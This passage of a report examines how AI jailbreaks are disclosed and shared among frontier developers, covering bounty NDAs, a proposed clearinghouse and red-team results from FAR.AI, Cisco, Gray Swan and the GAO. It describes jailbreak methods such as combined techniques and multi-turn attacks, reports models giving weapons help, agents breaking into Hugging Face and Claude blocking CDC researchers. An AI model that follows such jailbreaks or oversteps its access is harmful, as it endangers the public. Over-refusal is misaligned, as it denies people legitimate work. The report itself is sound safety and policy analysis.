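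One possible recipient is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. When a flaw affects several vendors, CERT/CC contacts them, arranges an embargo while they prepare fixes, and then publishes an advisory, so no vendor can keep the flaw secret indefinitely. FLARE-AI converts its reports into CERT/CC's format, including the affected parties and the planned disclosure date. A report of a universal flaw triggers CERT/CC's multi-vendor procedure. Two of the paper's authors work at CERT/CC.

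If the microbiologist reported through CERT/CC, one report would be enough, and SpaceXAI would also hear from an established institution, not just from someone it doesn't know. However, CERT/CC cannot make a company respond, and its procedure suits flaws that vendors can patch. Developers seldom know whether they have fixed a jailbreak, so it would be hard to decide when the embargo should end.

The tool's effect is still unknown. In trials, security researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found, which improved the form but could not show whether more reports reached more developers. Several organizations that helped design the tool have committed to receiving its reports. A better-organized email may still make little difference to a developer that ignores its safety inbox.

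### The case for secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the main argument for NDAs. If a researcher publishes a biological jailbreak before the developer can block it, somebody may use it to get help with a weapon. In biology, the model's answers are dangerous too, and a list of the questions a company considers most sensitive could help an attacker.

Critics of permanent NDAs object to silence that continues after the fix. Under coordinated disclosure, researchers were asked to stay silent for only a few months and could privately warn other affected parties in the meantime. A permanent NDA also hides how often a company's safeguards fail, which protects the company's reputation more than it protects the public. Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and read Amazon's Fable 5 report, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling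 an organization what's wrong with them".

Strict terms can also drive researchers away. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Other researchers post their findings on X. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, many commenters on the forum Hacker News criticized its NDA, and one who was interested in the subject still thought signing it was "a lot to ask". Developers may also fear that a documented report will be used against them in a lawsuit, which could be one reason some reports get no answer.

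Google's reasons for not running such a program concern usefulness rather than secrecy. It pays up to $20,000 for attacks that, for example, change a victim's account, but it does not think a reward program is "the right format" for problems with what its models say, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* that reports sent from inside a product automatically record details such as the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need these details to diagnose the problem and correct it through long-term training of the whole model.

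Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the exact model, version and means of access, and most reporting forms don't collect all of these. A form could ask for these details and also leave room to describe the method, which Google's buttons do not.

The point about training is weaker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples, and Anthropic had a classifier for Amazon's technique within three weeks. Other jailbreaks, such as the many-shot attack, have resisted quick fixes, but developers benefit more from early notice when a flaw takes longer to fix.

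### Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks

Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would open a channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 when it brought the model back on 1 July. Anthropic soon confirmed in a post that the channel was running on HackerOne, a platform that handles flaw reports for many companies. Its terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them, are far more open than those of the private bounties. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, and can publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Researchers may also report the same jailbreak to other affected developers, which the microbiologist is not allowed to do. Anthropic included its draft severity scale in the post, so researchers can see how the company is likely to judge their findings.

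The channel pays nothing and covers only hacking and only Fable 5. Anthropic also leaves it to the researcher to warn rivals and does not promise to pass on reports. A researcher with a jailbreak that works on four companies' models still has to write to the other three, at least two of which have no suitable form.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the channel is open because of outside pressure, since Anthropic needed to show that it could handle cyber jailbreaks properly after the government forced Fable 5 offline. The timing supports them, but there is also a practical reason to treat cyber and biology differently. A researcher can demonstrate a cyber jailbreak on a flaw that vendors patched years ago and publish the result safely, whereas instructions for making a virus more contagious stay dangerous. That difference justifies keeping the prompts and answers secret, but not stopping the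 microbiologist from telling Google.

### The proposed clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make some changes immediately. NDAs should cover the full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers warn governments and other developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Companies should publish their grading criteria and accept reports all year, on hacking as well as weapons. Where a company grades its own model, a researcher should ideally be able to appeal to an outside expert. If the company overrules the expert, its leaders should have to approve the decision, which should appear in published statistics. They also want the Forum's members to use their exchange heavily and disclose how much they use it.

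For the longer term, the two propose a clearinghouse, an independent body that receives reports of flaws and passes them to every affected developer. The microbiologist would submit her prompt once, after the clearinghouse checked her identity. Its staff would test the prompt and grade it on a standard scale developed with input from all the frontier developers, and outside biologists would check whether the answers were dangerous. The clearinghouse would then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It could also host shared data for training filters. Once the embargo ended, it would help her publish, pay her from a fund supported by the developers, and add the case to public statistics on how often each model fails and how quickly its developer fixes it.

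This would address most of the microbiologist's difficulties. Anthropic could no longer decide alone how serious her finding was, and OpenAI would hear about it on the same day. Parts of this already exist. 0DIN, the bounty firm with its own jailbreak rating, also coordinates between researchers and the companies whose models they break.

The clearinghouse itself raises harder problems. Unlike FLARE-AI, it would hold working jailbreaks for many models, some of them unfixed, which would make it an attractive target for any state that wanted to misuse them. Developers would fund the bounties and help write the grading scale, giving them influence over a body meant to be independent. The clearinghouse would need rules for downloadable models, which their makers cannot recall. It would also have to decide whether "all affected labs" includes Chinese ones. The Forum has avoided that question so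 far by sharing only among its six American members.

The proposal also depends on whether companies that now ignore reports will agree to receive them, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave rely on persuasion to get that agreement. They suggest that each developer announce it will adopt a shared severity scale if its competitors do, so that none has to publish unflattering figures alone.

### Exchanges with wider membership

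Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance proposed an exchange called SAFE in August 2026. It would include far more organizations than the Forum and, according to Muncaster, would apply equally to open and proprietary systems. Members would report security incidents and near misses in confidence, and a joint review would examine everything involved, including the model, its safeguards, the human operators and the suppliers. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings.

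The draft focuses on organizations that have had something go wrong, which suits failures by AI agents. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster that when a model uses access it should never have had, there is no patch to issue. He thinks near misses would be the most valuable reports, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. The draft suits an outsider's jailbreak less well, because it does not provide for a researcher who has found a weakness that nobody has exploited yet. If criminals had used the microbiologist's prompt against a company, that company could report the incident.

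SAFE was not yet an exchange in August, when its backers published an open request for proposals inviting others to help write the guidelines. Its usefulness to frontier developers will depend heavily on whether they contribute reports of their own failures. It would need cases like the July tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Department of Homeland Security lead a new AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), together with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Banks, electricity companies and hospitals already have similar centers, through which members report cyberattacks and receive warnings. The AI center would share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, so it would mainly serve organizations that use AI. A hospital might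 learn from it that attackers had found a way to manipulate its chatbot, but the plan does not require Google to tell OpenAI about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models.

There is little sign that the center has become part of AI flaw reporting. More than a year after the plan, the Linux Foundation still saw a gap for SAFE to fill. That same month, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited FLARE-AI and its connection to CERT/CC as early steps toward a clearinghouse, but did not mention the government's center.

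## Evidence on whether sharing made models harder to misuse

Every exchange described so far, whether running or proposed, is based on the assumption that a developer will act on a rival's warning and that doing so will make its own models harder to misuse. The Frontier Model Forum says that shared information supports its members' safety work, but it has published no figures.

If sharing makes models harder to misuse, a jailbreak that one developer finds should soon stop working on the others' models, and companies should be able to trace some of their bans to indicators from competitors. Among companies that share, the weaker safeguards should catch up with the stronger ones. Hostile users banned by one company should also have less success with the next.

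### From one company's discovery to another's fix

The best evidence would be a list of jailbreaks that one company reported to a competitor, with the dates when the company found each one, reported it, and saw it stop working on the competitor's model. Nobody publishes such a list, even for the 2024 notices.

In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic had a classifier for Amazon's technique in less than three weeks. But Anthropic was trying to get its product back on the market, a much stronger motive than a message from a rival. Three weeks is therefore probably close to the fastest a developer can manage, and is weak evidence of how long developers usually take.

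The reports that have been traced to particular fixes came from outsiders. According to FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, its tests of GPT-5 and its disclosure of results on whether models will try to persuade people of harmful ideas led OpenAI and Google to fix problems in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. FAR.AI is describing its own influence, but it names the models, which the Forum has never done. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

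Knowing about a vulnerability is not always enough to prevent misuse. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request that testers made directly, but that unskilled attackers got past its safeguards 98–100% of the time in every subject tested. A published jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the new one. DeepSeek could have found that jailbreak with a web search, so getting it from a rival developer would have given the company no new information.

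### Bans that began with a competitor's tip

Only one of the nine investigations of influence campaigns in Anthropic's September 2026 report began with a tip from OpenAI. Those nine are a small, selected sample. Nobody has published a similar count for hackers or people seeking weapons.

A full count of bans would still be hard to interpret, because the number can rise either when sharing works or when more hostile users arrive. A more useful measure would be how long an account stays active at one company after another company has flagged its owner. Developers could calculate this from the dates of the tips and the bans, which they already have.

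### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

Outsiders have much more data on whether safeguards are converging, because they can test models without the developers' help. The most thorough comparison is FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues), which tested the flagship models of four companies under the same conditions in July 2026.

The team collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and built software to combine them. The team then drew 1,000 combinations at random from hundreds of millions of possibilities, and an experienced tester put together 500 more by hand. The combinations were aimed at 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half of the requests were technical questions with hardly any legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed these questions.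 The other half were simpler and openly malicious.

Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers ran three rounds. They first tried each combination on eight requests in each subject and kept those that succeeded on at least half. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests and again kept those that succeeded on at least half. In the last round, they used all 72 requests in the subject and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75%.

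An AI model scored the answers, and its scores matched human labels on 89% of a 600-answer sample. It wrongly marked only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than the table shows.

| Model | Developer in the Forum? | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 built by hand | Average cost of finding one at random |
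|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | No | 63 | 385 | $58 |

More than three quarters of the tester's hand-built combinations worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok, and nearly half did on Gemini. Finding a jailbreak for cyberattacks alone cost $24 on Grok, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The costs assume the attacker has FAR.AI's software. The researchers found no universal jailbreaks for two other models, so they had no successful searches to average and instead estimated the minimum likely cost of finding one, if one exists.

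Google's flagship model, Gemini, failed this test more than 15 months after the Forum announced its agreement, so membership alone did not make members' safeguards equally strong. The exchange may still be useful, because Gemini might have done even worse without it, and each member decides for itself what to do with the jailbreaks it receives.

One clear improvement happened outside the Forum. The hand-built combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, the newer model was as weak as the older one or weaker. SpaceXAI had evidently found a way to strengthen the model's defenses in one subject without strengthening the others.

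Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers of defense. Anthropic added classifiers to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent with layered safeguards that July. Any competitor could have read about Anthropic's classifier method, which it published in February 2025, the month before the Forum announced its agreement. Developers with weaker safeguards probably lacked time, money or willingness to refuse more customers, and sharing information would not have provided these.

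OpenAI also had an advantage in this test. FAR.AI had helped it test and improve GPT-5's safeguards in 2025, so OpenAI's engineers may have known FAR.AI's style of attack. The researchers left out methods that adjust an attack according to the model's responses. Those methods cost more to run but can be especially effective against the best-defended models, so a zero in the table does not mean a model is secure.

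### A minimum standard made from existing defenses

FAR.AI published its test together with a proposed minimum standard. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can meet it with public defenses that several of them already use, so a model that fails is behind its peers. A model that passes may still be insecure.

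The researchers recommend several layers of defense. A developer can filter prompts and answers, monitor the model's hidden reasoning, look for warning signs in its internal activity, and train it to put the operator's instructions above the user's. A disguised request may get past a filter that checks only the text, but the model still has to work out what the request means, and a monitor that checks its reasoning may catch the request then.

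*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Duan et al., 2026) is a public review of five kinds of safeguard, from filtering training data to controlling who gets access, and of how frontier developers apply them.

The standard also gives a rough test of the Forum's exchange. It is built partly from members' own methods, so all six members should meet it if they shared their defenses as freely as their jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI met it, Google did not, and FAR.AI did not test Amazon, Meta or Microsoft.

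FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its standard when they buy AI systems. Such a standard could fill a gap, since *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research center GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge safeguards or compare them between models. But FAR.AI wrote the test, sets the pass mark and does paid work for some of the companies it ranks. Developers may also learn to block the listed techniques without making their models harder to attack in other ways, which is one reason FAR.AI plans to keep revising the list.

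### Other measurements by developer

The companies have ranked in much the same order on other tests since the agreement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores from Stanford University's safety tests in November 2025. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests on which 1 is a perfect score, GPT-5 scored 0.98, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.92, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 0.66, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.65 and Grok-4 0.40. Llama 4 came out about a week after the Forum announced its agreement, too soon for the exchange to have affected it.

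A test by the network equipment company Cisco is more directly relevant to sharing. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Cisco's attacks succeeded more often over a longer conversation than with one message. The success rate rose from 18.1% to 73.4% on Gemini 3 Pro, from 2.7% to 24.7% on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from 34.2% to 88.3% on a fast version of Grok 4.1. Claude models had the smallest increases.

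Two years earlier, Microsoft had warned other vendors about Crescendo, an attack that also works over several messages, and had published a remedy. Google knew of the problem whether or not Microsoft contacted it privately. Cisco's attacks may have differed from Crescendo, and the models are newer, but the warning evidently did not lead every recipient to build a lasting defense.

Cisco also tested requests about biological weapons on 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and SpaceXAI. The attacks succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, according to The Next Web. Strict safeguards can also block legitimate users. Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, according to the same article.

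Repeated measurements of one developer are rare. F5 Labs' *Adversarial Poetry and the Efficacy of AI Guardrails*, from a company that sells security products, gave Gemini 3 a security score of about 50 in December 2025, up from the low 40s for earlier versions. Google, a Forum member, therefore scored modestly higher during the agreement's first year but remained far behind OpenAI and Anthropic. The rise may reflect ordinary work on a new model rather than sharing.

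The newest figures come from the security start-up Gray Swan, whose *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. As of early December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a 5.7% chance for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had 1.4% and 2.9%, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had 2.3% and 3.3%.

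These gaps look small next to FAR.AI's hundredfold difference in cost, but Gray Swan averages over many attempts, while FAR.AI counts only techniques that work on most requests in a subject. Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of getting biological help from Gemini 4 Neon after 11 tries and from GPT-6.2 Astra after 24. The extra tries needed for Astra matter mostly because they give OpenAI more chances to notice the account.

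Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break models without knowing which ones they are attacking. The November contest covered 24 models, and the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nvidia is not a Forum member, but the difference could equally be because its Nemotron models are smaller and freely downloadable.

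The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which appeared on 1 December, accounts for whether models also refuse harmless requests, which the other tests mostly ignore. A model that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak but useless. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones on similar subjects, giving more weight to refusals. It includes disguised requests and covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as weapons of mass destruction and child abuse.

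Microsoft and Nvidia helped develop the list of risks behind the index. The company tests commercial models through the developers' own services, with their filters in place, but runs downloadable models without safety filters because an attacker could remove them. The index could show whether a member's safeguards improve without blocking more honest customers, but only after several more editions.

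### Whether switching still works

No study has followed banned users from one service to the next. The available evidence suggests that a determined person may not need to switch services. In the spring of 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), all four produced workable plans in under 12 hours each, two for a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and two for physical attacks on the electrical grid.

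The GAO did not disclose which service produced which plan, so its results can't be used to rank the services. Three of the four companies had been in the Forum's exchange for about a year, but their safeguards failed on subjects mostly outside the exchange's scope. The GAO also tested older models than FAR.AI did, which may be why Claude and ChatGPT failed the GAO's test while their successors' safeguards held in FAR.AI's.

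Someone who switches to a less secure model gives up little capability. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026) found that the latest flagship models had similar capability scores, mostly between 38% and 53%, while their security scores ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the answers they obtained were accurate or would have helped an attacker, but they cite research finding that jailbreaking barely reduces the competence of the most capable models.

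### Why none of this settles the cause

To show that sharing made models safer, researchers would need to know how the same companies' models performed on the same tests before March 2025. FAR.AI began its leaderboard in July 2026 and Artificial Analysis began its index in December. Older benchmarks go back further, but developers have trained against them, and today's models face attacks that nobody had invented in 2024.

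FAR.AI's test also covered only four developers, three of which belonged to the Forum. Even if Grok, the only model from a non-member, had been the only one to fail, a single failure assigned at random would have fallen on it a quarter of the time.

The companies differ in more than membership. OpenAI and Anthropic invested early in layered safeguards, and both worked with government testers. CyberScoop reports that between May and August 2025 OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, and access to its internal monitoring models. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to Claude and its classifiers. Either the early investment or the government testing could explain the two companies' lead without any help from competitors. Causation could also run the other way, since a company that cares about safeguards is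 more likely to join an exchange and use what it receives.

The Forum could produce better evidence from its own records. Its agreement covers weapons and hacking but barely covers propaganda. If sharing works, members should have improved more on the covered subjects than on the others, and more than non-members did over the same period. The planned pilot with outside developers would offer another comparison if someone tested those developers' models before they joined. Members could also test each jailbreak on every member's models on the day someone reports it and again a month later.

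### Measured effects in other fields

Research on phishing websites comes closest to directly measuring the effect of sharing. Banks hire competing specialist companies to get fake versions of their sites removed. For *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (2008), Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton compared six months of phishing addresses from several sources, including two such companies. Each company was unaware of many sites that others already knew about, or learned of them late, and those sites stayed online longer. There is no comparable measurement of the harm from not sharing for AI.

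The finding applies best to indicators, such as an address that hackers use. As with the address of a fake bank site, a second company can search for it immediately and act the same day. With a jailbreak, the recipient has to build a defense first. When a host removes a phishing page, the site disappears for everyone, but each AI company has to ban a user separately.

Online platforms that look for child sexual abuse images share hashes of known images, so that when one platform finds an image, the others can block it. The platforms report how many matches they find, which shows that the matching works. These counts don't measure how much abuse the system prevents, because they can rise when detection improves or when more material is circulating.

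Sharing lists of known images works because people pass the same images around for years, and image-matching tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA still recognize a picture after small edits. A shared list of jailbreak prompts would not catch FAR.AI's software, which can produce a new combination for every attempt.
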